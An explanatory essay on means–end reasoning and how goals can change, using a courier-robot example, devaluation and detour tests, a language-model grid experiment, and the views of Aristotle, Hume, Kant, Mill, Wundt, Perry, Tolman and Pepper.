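# How ends select means, and how means can change ends

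## Ends, means and the ways a goal can change

Means–end reasoning is how an agent works out what to do to achieve a goal. Few goals can be reached with a single action, so the agent, whether a person, an animal or a machine, breaks the goal into steps and then takes them. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have disagreed about whether the goal guides the choice of steps and stays the same, or whether choosing the steps, practising them and putting effort and resources into them may change the goal.

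Suppose a courier robot has to deliver a parcel to a locked office, and the key is in the caretaker's room downstairs. The robot fetches the key, unlocks the door and puts the parcel on the desk.

The robot's end, or goal, is what it acts for the sake of, which here is the delivery. A means is an act, object or state that the robot pursues because it brings about the end or is part of it, such as the trip downstairs, the key or the unlocked door. A subgoal is an intermediate state, such as having the key in its gripper, that the robot aims at because it serves a further goal. Asking "Why?" at each step shows the order. The robot takes the key to unlock the door, and it unlocks the door to deliver the parcel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* describes an account on which such questions divide any intentional action into steps towards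 a stopping point, as when someone chops nuts because she is making a salad. A final end is one that the agent does not pursue for the sake of anything further. The robot's final end is for the parcel to be on the desk, whoever puts it there.

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) distinguish goals from desires, which may never affect behaviour, and from habits, which may not be rational. Goals also combine with new knowledge, so a runner who wants to avoid injury will start to stretch after learning that stretching helps. Saying that the robot "wants" the key is a claim about how it chooses, not about what it feels.

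A plan is the sequence of steps the robot intends for this errand. A policy is a rule that gives the robot's action in each situation, including when it has dropped the key or found the stairs closed. A system can have a policy without a plan, as a thermostat does.

Neither a plan nor a policy states how much the robot cares about anything. A utility function does. It assigns each complete outcome (a whole course of events, not one moment in it) a number for how strongly the agent prefers it. The courier's might be

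$$U = dD + kK - cB$$

where $D$ is 1 if the parcel arrives and 0 if it does not, $K$ is 1 if the robot ends the day holding the key and 0 otherwise, and $B$ is the share of its battery that it has used. Let $d = 1$, $c = 2$ and $k = 0$. With $k$ at zero the key has no worth of its own, only what it borrows from the delivery. Suppose that fetching it raises the chance of delivery from 0 to 0.9 and uses a fifth of the battery. The robot then gains $0.9 - 2 \times 0.2 = 0.5$ by going downstairs, so it goes.

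Only comparisons between outcomes matter in such a function. Multiplying all the numbers by the same positive factor, or adding the same constant to them, changes no preference between outcomes, as Abel and Ho recall from the work of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave utility theory its axioms. A robot that doubles $d$, $k$ and $c$ together has the same preferences as before. It has come to value deliveries more only if their value has risen relative to something else, such as battery charge.

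### Causes and parts

Fetching the key helps cause the delivery and is over before the delivery happens. Playing the first movement of a sonata, by contrast, is part of playing the sonata, and a pianist who has played all the movements has played the sonata. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) counts both kinds of step as means. It also includes steps that meet a precondition, such as registering for a conference, and steps that prevent an obstacle, such as getting vaccinated so that illness doesn't ruin the school year.

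This difference affects whether choosing a means can change the end. The robot can use a spare key, or have a clerk open the door from inside, and still make the same delivery. But a pianist who replaces the first movement with some other piece is no longer playing that sonata. Some ends are also vague enough that their parts are still undecided. A host who wants to give her guests a good evening has to decide whether it will consist of dinner, music or talk, and this choice also settles what she is aiming at.

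### Five kinds of change

An agent's aims might seem to change in several ways while it works through the steps toward them. Five are worth distinguishing, because evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

| Change | What happens | The courier |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoal revision | The agent swaps one means for another and keeps the end | The hook is empty, so the robot looks for a clerk to open the door |
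| Specification | The agent makes a vague end more definite | "Deliver the parcel" becomes "put the parcel on the addressee's desk before noon" |
| Reappraisal | The agent values an end more or less after learning what its means cost or what follows from it | After a week of draining trips downstairs, the robot gives deliveries less weight against battery charge |
| Independence of a means | The agent now pursues a former means for its own sake | The robot collects the key on days when it has nothing to deliver |
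| Replacement | One end gives way to another without having been achieved | The robot leaves the parcel in the corridor and starts to map the building |

Revising a subgoal does not change the final end, however much the behaviour changes. The robot has learned something about what will open the door, but $d$, $k$ and $c$ stay the same.

Independence and replacement do change the final end. Independence adds a second one. $k$ rises above zero while $d$ may stay the same, so the robot now has two ends to pursue and may have to trade one against the other. In replacement, $d$ falls to zero and another end takes its place. The clause "without having been achieved" excludes a robot that delivers one parcel and turns to the next.

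Some apparent replacements are only revisions. Suppose the dispatcher cancels the delivery and the robot puts the parcel down. If the robot's final end was the delivery, that end is gone. If its final end was to carry out the dispatcher's orders, the delivery was a subgoal, which the robot has revised. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so classifying the change requires knowing which end was final.

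Specification is harder to classify. A parcel left on the desk at three in the afternoon was arguably a success under the vague end, or at least not a clear failure, and is a failure under the specified one. In that sense the end has changed. But nothing that clearly failed before now succeeds, whereas after a replacement, things that had no bearing on success, such as an accurate map, become the measure of it. A utility function cannot represent specification well because it already assigns a number to every complete outcome. An agent with a vague end has not yet assigned some of those numbers, and does so as it goes.

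Reappraisal can mean that an agent values an end less, or that it values the end as much as before but gives it up because of what the means involve. The two look alike from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a reformer who could improve college policy only by killing the old don who blocks every change. One reply in that debate is that the need to kill him is itself a strong reason against improving the policy. A reformer who gives up for this reason may care about college policy as much as she did before. She already objected to murder, and has now learned that the improvement requires it. The courier robot can give up an errand in the same way. If the trip downstairs turns out to take half the battery, fetching the key is worth $0.9 - 2 \times 0.5 = -0.1$, and the robot stays where it is with its utility function unchanged. The final end has lost value for the robot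 only if $d$ itself has fallen relative to $c$, which would also show up on other errands, including those that use little battery.

### Take away the point of the means

We can't tell which of these changes, if any, has occurred by watching the robot fetch the key on an ordinary day. A single choice is usually consistent with valuing the chosen thing either as a means or as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant trying to help her should look for healthier ice cream rather than cook more vegetables.

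The devaluation test separates the two readings by removing the value of the end and checking whether the agent still pursues the means. In the courier example, somebody props the office door open. If the robot wanted the key only to open the door, it should now leave the key on its hook, because fetching it no longer raises the chance of delivery and the trip's net value is $0 - 2 \times 0.2 = -0.4$. Psychologists first ran tests of this kind on animals that had learned to work for food. According to Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, a goal-directed action stops once its outcome is worthless, while a habitual one continues.

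Strictly, the open door devalues the unlocking but not the delivery. It also breaks the causal link between key and delivery. Cancelling the delivery would devalue the final end itself. Both manipulations are informative. According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, a paper on actions and habits, an action counts as goal-directed when it responds both to changes in what it causes and to changes in what those consequences are worth.

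*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to the courier case. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight language model, steer a figure through a grid to a goal square by the shortest path. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still collected it in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves went towards the key. So the model mostly treated the key as a means, but the key still had some pull when it was useless. The researchers conjecture that this pull comes from training, where the model learned to associate keys in games with progress. It is unlikely that a means gained independence during the experiment, because the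 model was not learning from one run to the next.

In a further set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal, and the key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67 percent of runs, somewhat more than the half expected if nothing favoured either route. This fits a weakness of the test that the courier example illustrates. Suppose $k$ is 0.3, so that the robot does value the key for itself. With the door open, the trip is still worth only $0.3 - 0.4 = -0.1$, so the robot stays put and passes the test. Ignoring the key therefore shows only that any independent value it has is smaller than the 0.4 deducted for the trip, and the test is more sensitive when the key is easier to reach.

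### What persistence leaves open

Suppose the robot goes downstairs although the door is open. It may have acquired a new end. It may be acting out of habit, with the start of the errand triggering the trip regardless of the trip's value. Or it may not have noticed that the door is open, and is still pursuing its old end based on an outdated belief.

Machines may act on false beliefs. In a grid navigation task without keys, Arghal and colleagues trained a decoder to extract the model's representation of the grid from its internal activations. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. The decoder was imprecise, so the figure is rough, but it is enough to make a wrong move poor evidence that a model has no goal.

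Human studies have the same problem, and the experimenter may also have failed to remove the outcome's value. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, re-examined experiments in which people pressed keys for snacks, ate one snack until they were full, and often went on pressing for it. Earlier researchers had interpreted this as habit. When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money instead and made one outcome a loss, most of their 107 participants showed goal-directed control, and those who persisted were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. In the older data, people also persisted more when the snack still appealed to them. De Houwer, Tanaka and colleagues (2018), in *Kicking the habit*, had already argued that a devaluation test is valid only if it is sensitive enough and targets the outcome that controls the behaviour. For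 example, a courier that needs the key for tomorrow's delivery is right to fetch it even when today's door is open.

This line of defence can be extended indefinitely. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2022) discuss a professor who keeps walking to the old entrance of his building although he means to use the new one. One can always say that he has a leftover goal of using the old entrance. However many hidden goals an experimenter rules out, a critic can propose another, so the claim that some goal drives every act becomes unfalsifiable. This objection is sound against goals invented after seeing the result, but not against a goal that is named beforehand and predicts what the agent will do in a situation it has not yet met.

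### Block the usual route

A second test creates such a situation by closing the stairs that the robot always uses to reach the key and leaving a lift at the other end of the building. A robot that is aiming at the key will look for another way down, while one with only a habit tied to the stairs will have nothing to do. Biologists and systems theorists identify goal-directedness in much the same way. *Mind Everywhere*, a paper on goals in living things, lists both persistence through difficulty and having several ways to reach the same result.

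An agent's first move after its path is blocked is a poor guide to its goal. In *A New Paradigm for the Study of Cognitive Flexibility*, people walked to a target house by a route they had learned, and then found the path blocked. They chose a new path, but many of them first set off in the old direction and then corrected themselves. Habit and goal can both affect a single walk, so an observer has to wait and see where the agent ends up.

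A detour shows that the key, or something beyond it, is guiding the robot. It does not show whether the key is a means, since a robot that needs the key for a locked door will also take the lift. We can learn more by combining the two tests. If we prop the door open, make sure the robot has registered this, and close the stairs, a robot that wanted the key only for the door will ignore the key. A robot that runs on habit will head for the stairs and get stuck. A robot that takes the lift, even though it knows the door is open and has no other use for the key, most likely values the key for its own sake.

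Even then, the block has to be new to the robot. A policy covers every situation, so if the designers closed the stairs on some training days, taking the lift may be as automatic as taking the stairs. Schulz and Scheuber argue more generally that an agent can solve a simple devaluation task in many ways, so its behaviour alone rules out few explanations. For machines, they propose comparing a briefly trained copy with one trained at length, testing without feedback so that the agent learns nothing from the test, and checking separately whether it has learned which outcome each response produces. Where the network allows it, they would also silence the pathway that links cue to response and see whether the agent then stops working for the worthless outcome.

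## Choosing means to a given end, from Aristotle to Wundt

Aristotle begins the *Nicomachean Ethics* (fourth century BC) with the crafts. Bridle-making serves riding, and riding, like every other military activity, serves strategy, whose end is victory. Aristotle says the end of the higher art is preferable to the ends of the arts beneath it, because people pursue the lower ends for the sake of the higher one. An army that gave up its cavalry would have no use for bridles, however good.

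This ranking applies to the arts, but the people who practise them may have other aims. A bridle-maker can work for his wages and not care who wins the war.

Aristotle also ranks ends by why we choose them. We choose wealth and flutes only for the sake of something else. We choose honour, pleasure and virtue for themselves, but also because we think they will make us happy. Happiness is the one thing we never choose for the sake of anything else. To show that we value honour for itself, he points out that we would still choose it if nothing came of it. This is a devaluation test done as a thought experiment. So one thing can be both a means and an end, like a key that the courier robot needs for the door and also values for itself. The ranking leaves open whether something can start as a mere means and become an end later.

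### Working back from the end

In Book III, Aristotle says that we deliberate about means, not ends. A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, or an orator about whether to persuade. Each assumes the end and asks what would produce it. If several means would, he looks for the one that would do it most easily and best. If only one would, he asks what would produce that, and so on until he reaches something he can do himself. He then takes the steps in reverse order, starting with the last one he found.

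Elsewhere Aristotle gives the example of a doctor who wants to make a patient healthy. Health requires a uniform state of the body, that state requires warmth, and the doctor can produce warmth by rubbing. So he rubs the patient, the patient grows warm, the body becomes uniform and the patient recovers. Aristotle compares this backward search from end to means to the analysis of a geometrical construction, and programmers later built a similar search into computers.

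The end stays fixed throughout, but it does not always determine the choice of means. If rubbing and a hot bath would warm the patient equally well, the doctor has to consider other things, such as the patient's comfort or the price of firewood. Choosing the means that works "most easily and best" therefore involves other ends, though they need not change how much the doctor cares about health.

According to Aristotle, someone who needs money and cannot get it gives up the search for means, but they may still want what the money was for. Aristotle distinguishes wishing for ends from choosing means. We can wish for immortality, or for a particular athlete to win, but we choose only what we think we can bring about ourselves. Giving up a plan is therefore weak evidence that someone no longer wants the end.

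The translation "means" is disputed. Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, notes that the Greek phrase is closer to "things toward ends", and many modern scholars have therefore concluded that Aristotle thinks we can deliberate about what an end consists in. She rejects this reading because it erases the distinction he was drawing. On her account, deliberation is only one kind of reasoning, and it concerns practical matters within our power, such as where a general should pitch camp. Our ends are not in our power, because nature supplies them. We can still reason about them, but when Aristotle inquires into happiness he uses verbs such as "consider" and "examine" rather than "deliberate". Her evidence about his vocabulary is strong, but it does not settle whether a person who examines happiness in this way may end up aiming at something different.

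### Where the chain stops

Aristotle argues that there must be something we want for its own sake. If we chose everything for the sake of something else, the series of ends would go on to infinity and our desire would be "empty and vain".

The argument is easier to assess if we assume that a mere means is worth exactly as much as the next thing it leads to. In an endless series of such means, all of them could be worth 1, or 5, or nothing, and the series gives no reason to prefer one figure to another. A circle of means has the same problem. If a man works to earn money, earns money to buy food, and eats to have the strength to work, but wants none of these for itself, he has no reason to continue, though he may well do so anyway. The argument is better as an account of what would make desire reasonable than as a prediction of what people do.

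It also doesn't show that there is only one final end. Let $F(x, y)$ mean that we do $x$ for the sake of $y$, where $y$ is a final end. At most, the argument supports

$$\forall x\, \exists y\; F(x, y)$$

which means that everything we do serves some final end. The claim that one final end lies behind everything we do is

$$\exists y\, \forall x\; F(x, y)$$

and this does not follow. Someone who exercises for her health and plays chess for fun satisfies the first formula, and she may have two final ends.

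Aristotle may not have made this mistake. The passage begins with "if", and he later allows that there may be several final ends, in which case the chief good is "the most final of these". He also argues separately for a single highest end. One argument is that politics directs the other arts, so its end must include theirs. But an end that includes many others may just be a collection of them. His better argument is that everyone wants happiness and nobody wants it for the sake of anything else. Yet he admits that this agreement is largely verbal, since even the same man may identify happiness with health when he is ill and with wealth when he is poor. If "happiness" only names whatever a person most wants at the time, the argument doesn't show that everyone has the same end.

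The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to a book of 1751, drew a more modest conclusion from the same kind of regress, inferring only that "something" must be desirable on its own account. If you ask a man why he exercises, he will say he wants to keep his health. If you ask why he wants health, he will say sickness is painful. If you then ask why he hates pain, he can't give a reason. He might also say he needs his health for his work, his work for money, and money for pleasure. The example suggests two things desirable on their own account, because the man exercises both to avoid pain and to gain pleasure.

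### Reason and given ends

Hume also denied that reason could choose where these chains end. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he argued that reason can compare ideas and discover what causes what, but that neither activity moves anyone to act. Knowing that one thing causes another makes no difference to a person who doesn't care about either. The prospect of pain or pleasure makes us averse to a thing or makes us desire it, and this feeling then spreads to whatever reason identifies as a cause of that thing.

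According to Hume, reason cannot oppose a passion either. Passions such as anger and thirst cannot be false because, unlike beliefs, they don't represent the world. We call a passion unreasonable only when it comes with a mistaken belief that something exists or that some means will work, and even then only the belief is unreasonable. He therefore writes that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He accepts the consequence that someone who would rather let the whole world perish than have his finger scratched need not be reasoning badly.

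For Hume, wanting a means is "only secondary". It depends on the belief that the means will bring about the end, and once a person stops believing this, the means "must become indifferent". Similarly, we expect a courier robot that needs a key only to open a door to leave the key on its hook after somebody props the door open. Reasoning can thus change everything a person does without changing his final ends.

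Learning a fact can change what we want as a means without changing what we want as an end. In Hume's example, a man desires a fruit for its flavour and stops desiring it when he learns that he was wrong about the taste, but he still wants things that taste good. The same defence works in a great many cases where learning facts seems to change what we want, which makes Hume's view hard to refute. A critic has to establish what the person wanted for its own sake before learning the new fact.

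Immanuel Kant, in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), agreed with Hume that an end gives us reason to take its means, though they disagreed about whether reason can command anything apart from our desires. Kant's principle is that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means in his power, so far as reason decides his conduct. He calls this analytic, meaning that it follows from the concept of willing an end. If I will something as my own effect, I already think of myself as causing it, and so as using the means.

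Kant illustrates this with someone who wants to bisect a line. She needs geometry to discover that she must draw two intersecting arcs from its ends. But if she knows that this is the only reliable method and she fully wills to bisect the line, then she wills to draw the arcs. The principle covers only necessary means, so it doesn't help us choose between two sufficient ones. We also can't use it to judge the end. Kant remarks that a doctor's recipe for curing a patient and a poisoner's recipe for killing one are equally good as recipes.

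Interpreters of Kant disagree about someone who seems to will an end but refuses a means she knows to be necessary. Most take Kant to be stating a norm, so that she is irrational but may still have the end. Lee (2018), in *Willing the End Means Willing the Means*, takes him to be describing what it is to will an end, so that her refusal counts against her having willed it at all. Kant's qualification "so far as reason decides his conduct" seems to favour the usual reading, because it suggests that people can will an end and still refuse the means. An observer can treat her refusal as direct evidence about her end only on Lee's reading.

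On either reading, the principle does not require anyone to keep an end. Kant says that we can always escape such a precept by giving up the purpose. A person who learns that her aim requires something dreadful can be consistent either by doing it or by dropping the aim.

Kant thinks everyone wants happiness but nobody can say definitely what it consists in. Riches, for example, may bring anxiety and envy, and a long life may be miserable. Because the end is so indefinite, people cannot derive the necessary means from it and have to rely on general advice about what usually makes people happy.

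### How pursuit can change an end

Hume also described a change in the other direction. *Of curiosity, or the love of truth*, another section of the *Treatise*, discusses a rich man who enjoys hunting for the exercise, the attention and the uncertainty. He will spend hours chasing partridges, which he can eat, but gets no satisfaction from shooting crows, because they are useless. He does not much want the meat, since he ignores far greater profits elsewhere. The meat's usefulness holds his attention, and he enjoys the chase only when he is attentive. Once he is hunting, though, he comes to care about the birds themselves and is upset when he misses.

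Hume says gambling works in a similar way. Many people pass up a sure gain to play, so money cannot be their only motive, but the same people get no satisfaction from playing for nothing. Hume claims more generally that when we pursue an end with passion, we come to care about the end itself, even if the passion came from the pursuit. This is a reappraisal, because the end gains value while the agent works for it. Hume places it "in the heat of the action", and it may fade after the hunt.

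His hunter also shows a limit of the devaluation test. If someone stops acting when an outcome loses its value, the outcome mattered to them, but it was not necessarily their final end. The hunter would stop shooting partridges if they became inedible, and an observer would wrongly conclude that he had been hunting for food, when food was only a condition of his enjoying the chase.

John Stuart Mill described a more lasting change in chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1861). He was defending the claim that people desire nothing as an end except happiness, and he had to account for people who desire virtue for its own sake. He answered that something we first want as a means to happiness can become part of it. He compared virtue mainly to money, which we want at first only for what it will buy. Because we constantly associate money with the things it buys, having it becomes pleasant in itself,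 and we come to want it as part of our happiness. The same can happen with virtue, power and fame.

As evidence, Mill notes that the desire to possess money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and can keep growing while the desires that money would satisfy fade. On Hume's account, someone who wanted money only as a means would become indifferent to it once those other desires had gone. The miser does not, so on Hume's terms he must have acquired a new passion. The case suggests this but doesn't prove it, because an old man who hoards may be afraid of illness or saving for his children. Mill also recognised that habit can keep people acting after desire has gone, so even on his own view, persistence alone would not have proved his point.

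G. E. Moore attacked Mill's account in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, so Moore asked whether the actual coins were supposed to be part of a person's pleasant feelings. If they were not, someone who wants money for itself wants something besides happiness, and Mill's claim that happiness is our only end is false. Moore thought Mill had hidden this by blurring the distinction between a means to happiness, such as coins that help to cause pleasure, and a part of happiness.

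The best reply is that Mill meant the enjoyment of having money, rather than the money itself, is part of happiness. He treats happiness as a whole made up of many enjoyments. A miser's pleasure in his savings can be one of these, just as pleasure in music can, even if it leads to no later pleasure. This removes the absurdity about coins, but leaves open whether the miser wants the pleasure or the money. Suppose he could get the same pleasure from falsely believing that he was rich. If that would satisfy him just as well, his end is the enjoyment, and Mill can say that the miser's idea of happiness has become more specific. If he would insist on the real money, then money has become a separate end, as Moore's objection implies. In both cases money has gained a value for him beyond what it would buy.

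Mill's new ends all began as means, but the German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt allowed for ends that had played no part in the original plan. In his *Ethik* (1886) he called this the heterogony of ends, from Greek words for "other" and "origin". A person acts on a motive, and the action has effects that were not part of the motive. Some of these effects please or trouble her and give her new motives, and acting on those has further unforeseen effects. For example, a woman might join a choir to keep a friend company, discover that she sings well, and start taking lessons. Singing well is now one of her ends, though it was never a means of keeping her friend company. She may still want to keep her friend company, or the new end may replace the old one, so that she no longer cares whether the friend comes.

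If Wundt is right, the purpose an activity serves now is poor evidence of why it began. An observer who met the woman at her lessons would probably guess that she had joined the choir to learn to sing. A follower of Hume could still object that she always wanted enjoyment and has merely found a new source of it. To answer this objection, we would need to know whether she would give up singing for something she enjoyed more, and we cannot learn that from how she came to sing.

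## Purpose as the selection of subordinate acts, 1890 to 1958

Hume, Mill and Wundt wrote mainly about people, who can say what they want. The American psychologist William James looked for a sign of purpose that an observer could also find in an animal. *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior*, a chapter on the history of the idea, quotes at length from his *Principles of Psychology* (1890), in which he compares Romeo with iron filings. Filings fly straight to a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they stick to the card and stay there. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet, but if a wall stands between them, he climbs it or finds a way round. Likewise, air bubbles stay trapped under an upturned jar of water, while a frog swims down and out under the rim. James described what Romeo and the frog do as "the fixed end, the varying means", and he took it as the mark of a mind. Closing the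 stairs to see whether the courier robot takes the lift is a test of the same kind.

We can use James's criterion to decide when to suspect a purpose, but not to explain what it is for an animal to act because of an end. Many mindless things also reach the same state from different starting points.

### Perry on thermostats and learning

Ralph Barton Perry, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), went through such cases in turn. A sliding body slows down and stops, but it did not slide for the sake of stopping. Rest is only the moment in the process that people happen to notice. A candle flame regains its shape after a gust of wind, but only because the gust has passed. A house with a thermostat is different, because it has a mechanism that acts against the disturbance. Perry summarised this kind of adjustment as

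$$E + R = C$$

where $E$ is what the environment does, $R$ is the response and $C$ is a constant result. If a cold night takes five degrees from the house, the furnace adds five and the net change is zero. Coughing fits the same formula, and so does migration, if we take the bird's whole flight as the response to the whole change of season.

Perry denied that any of these responses occurs because of its result. Once we know the rule, we can predict the response from the stimulus alone. For the result to explain the response, he argued, the response would have to occur when it leads to that result and not otherwise. A thermostat fails this condition because, if the radiators are disconnected, it will keep firing the furnace even though the house gets no warmer.

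Perry therefore reserved the word "purpose" for behaviour that an agent can modify, and in a 1918 article he took "docility", in the old sense of teachability, as the mark of purpose. Edward Tolman, in *Instinct and Purpose* (1920), illustrates the idea with a cat in a cage. Over repeated trials the cat learns the act that opens the door and drops the others. If the experimenter replaces the wire loop that opens the door with a latch, a docile cat will in time learn to lift the latch instead of pulling. The results of an act therefore affect whether the cat performs it.

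Strictly, the results that make this difference are in the past, but a purpose concerns the future. Perry connected the two through expectation. He had provisionally defined purpose as the determination of an action by its agreement with what the agent expects. Expectation was still central in his later lectures, according to the Gifford Lectures' *Ralph Barton Perry*.

Inherited responses raise a harder problem for docility. Perry allowed that natural selection might explain why birds fly south, in which case the response exists today because of what it achieved for earlier birds. Learned and inherited acts would then both exist because of past results. But learning depends on the individual's own results, so the individual can change its behaviour when those results change. A bird with a fixed instinct would fly south even if its home winters had become mild.

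### Tolman's three kinds of response

Tolman also wanted to describe how purpose works rather than how it feels. He compared a human being to a slot machine that sometimes gives sweets for a penny, sometimes music and sometimes nothing. Something inside the machine must change between pennies. To describe what changes, he divided responses into three classes.

An independent reflex, such as a sneeze or the kick that follows a tap on the knee, happens in much the same way whatever else the organism is doing. A subordinate act is part of a larger activity, as biting, chewing and swallowing are parts of eating. A determining adjustment is an internal state that readies one group of subordinate acts. For example, an animal handles an object when it is curious, attacks the same object when it is angry and rejects it when it is frightened.

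Tolman added the internal state to explain the behaviour of babies. A baby's steps are irregular, but while it is in the mood to walk, all its movements are walking movements of some sort. He thought that when individual acts vary but remain of the same kind, something must be keeping the kind constant. He proposed defining instinct as this two-level arrangement, in opposition to psychologists who considered it a fixed, inherited pattern of movement.

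Adjustments can form a hierarchy. In Tolman's example, a man walks to confront a business opponent. His leg movements depend on a walking adjustment, which depends on his anger. The anger depends on a business adjustment, which depends on his general social and domestic life. Only the lowest adjustment releases movements, and each higher one releases the adjustment below it.

This resembles Aristotle's ranking of bridle-making under riding and riding under strategy, but Tolman's ranking is causal. A higher adjustment triggers a lower one, whether or not the lower one helps it. The man's concern for his business may make him angry, and the angry visit may then drive away a customer.

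### The caged cat

Tolman took his main case from the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who had shut hungry kittens in a cage with food outside. A kitten would claw, bite and squeeze for eight or ten minutes until it happened to pull a loop or lift a latch, and then went out and ate. Tolman thought the order of these acts only looked random, because each movement brought the kitten up against another part of the cage, which set off the next. He found similar disorder in a description of a bird building a nest. The bird threw sticks out of the basket and pulled out many twigs while tugging at a tangled one, but it ended up with a neat nest.

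He drew his definition from these cases. Behaviour is purposive when an internal adjustment makes a group of acts ready, persists while they fail, and ends when one of them removes the condition that caused the adjustment. The acts are the means, and removing the cause fulfils the purpose. For the kitten, the cause is hunger, which eating removes.

This definition does not require learning. If a cat took as long to escape on its hundredth trial as on its first, Tolman held that it would still be hitting about "in order to get out", but Perry would have had no evidence of docility. Perry wanted the result to explain both why the cat stops and why it does one thing rather than another. On the first trial, the result explains only why the cat stops.

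Ordinary usage favours Tolman, since someone can try to escape from a fire without ever having been in one before. His definition excludes a gas molecule that bounces around a box until it escapes through a hole. The molecule goes on bouncing outside, so its escape has not ended any internal state that was driving it. A heating system might try the gas boiler, then try an electric heater, then close the vents, and stop when the house is warm. It seems to meet all of Tolman's conditions, although it never learns anything. Tolman would probably not have minded calling it purposive, because he insisted that purposive behaviour is mechanical and in principle predictable. Persistence is a different ability from docility, because an agent can keep trying alternatives until one works without learning to start with a better one next time.

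An experiment by Tolman's student D. A. Macfarlane, described in *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior*, combined the two. Rats learned to swim through a maze to reach food. Macfarlane then raised the floor so that they had to wade, and after a single run they did as well as before. So the rats had not just learned a set of swimming strokes. The chapter concludes that they had learned where the food was and how to get there, though a fixed sequence of left and right turns would also have carried over from swimming to wading.

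This matters for docility, because "the successful act" can mean either a movement or what the movement achieves. If a rat gets food for pressing a lever with its right paw, it may next use its left paw or its nose. The result, a pressed lever, therefore describes what the rat has learned better than the movements do.

### Trying acts in thought

Tolman's next example is a man trapped in a burning hotel. The man may rush about as blindly as the cat, or he may stop to think. Tolman treated such thoughts as internal stand-ins for stimuli that the man would meet if he acted. The man sees a door and imagines going through it, which brings to mind a corridor. The corridor brings to mind stairs or a lift, and these bring to mind the open road. Then he runs. If no imagined route leads outside, he goes back in thought to where he started and tries another exit.

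Tolman's man reasons forwards from the door in front of him until he reaches something that suits his end, whereas Aristotle's doctor reasoned backwards from health to the rubbing he could do at once. Thinking also lets an expected result determine which act occurs, even on a first attempt. This partly meets Perry's demand without repeated trials, although the man still needs memories of other corridors and stairs.

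Tolman added that thinking requires something to hold back the urge to act, which is why people in extreme fear don't think. He said too much practice in holding back could make a person almost unable to act, a condition supposedly typical of college professors.

The man's wish to get out may not determine which exit he tries. Suppose he has heard that stairs and lift shafts act as chimneys in a fire, and that it is better to shout from a window. He is now readier to go to the window, because the thought of it appeals both to his desire to escape and to what Tolman called a "social-subservience" adjustment, a tendency to do what society recommends. So a second aim can help select the means to the first aim without changing that aim.

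### When the end does not stay fixed

James had described the end as fixed, but Tolman's cat can lose its end while pursuing it. The cat bruises itself as it thrashes about, and the bruises may gradually frighten it until fear replaces the food-getting adjustment. When the door opens, the frightened cat keeps struggling, or runs off and hides, instead of eating.

Here the means change what the cat is after. Wundt had described how the unforeseen effects of an action can give a person new motives, and in this case the effect is an injury caused by the cat's own attempts to get food. The change involves no reasoning about whether food is worth less than safety.

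It is less clear whether the change replaces a final end. Tolman says that fear has replaced the original adjustment without satisfying it. But the cat's body still needs food, and if the cat came out an hour later and ate, we would say that fear had suppressed the old end for a while. Fear would have fully replaced that end only if the cat no longer sought food once it was calm. Exhaustion is different because a cat too tired to move has stopped trying without another end taking over.

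Habit can also remove part of the hierarchy. Tolman thought that as an adult's steps become automatic, the walking adjustment is needed less. It may fade or even disappear, so that the whole habit directly serves the anger or ambition above it. When the habit breaks down, as it may on rough ground, the walking adjustment seems to come back, though Tolman did not want to insist on this last point.

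The higher ends remain after such a change. The man still wants to confront his opponent and has lost only an intermediate aim he no longer needs. Walking would become independent only if he kept walking for its own sake after the quarrel was over. The philosopher Stephen Pepper later called that kind of change the "independence mutation", and the psychologist Gordon Allport called it functional autonomy.

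### Pepper's selective systems

Pepper, who like Tolman taught at the University of California, built a theory of value around a similar structure in *The Sources of Value* (1958). He called it a selective system, a process that contains its own standard for accepting some acts and rejecting others. *Survival Value* (Pepper, 1969) explains how this works in purposive behaviour. A drive such as thirst creates tensions that move the animal to act, and it also determines what conditions would relieve those tensions. Each act is correct or incorrect according to how far it helps bring about those conditions.

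Pepper, in *On a Descriptive Theory of Value*, gives the example of his morning shower. He turns the knob, making the water a little too cold, then a little too hot, until it is right. A thermometer can measure the water from icy to steaming, but only a drive makes one temperature the right one.

Suppose someone wants the water at 38 degrees and it comes out at 33. They turn the knob and get 40. The error has fallen from five degrees to two, so the turn was useful even though they have to turn the knob again. Tolman's definition covers the act that finally succeeds, whereas Pepper's also ranks the acts that miss the goal.

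Pepper says that after a strenuous game of tennis, the right temperature would be cool. This is a revised subgoal rather than a new end, because he explains the right temperature by what would satisfy his body in its present condition.

A single selective system therefore uses its drive as the standard for selecting acts, but does not select the drive itself. Pepper looked to other systems to do that. When several people's purposes meet, he thought, the social situation becomes a selective system that adjusts their goals to one another, an idea he credited to John Dewey. He also counted natural selection as such a system, since it produced the drives and favours the survival of the species over any individual's satisfaction.

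Natural selection has no drive, however, so its "aim" is only the result it tends to produce. It also changes which drives are common in later generations, not what a living person wants. Pepper thought that a society's survival could require its members to sacrifice satisfactions to duties, but people who do so may want those satisfactions as much as ever.

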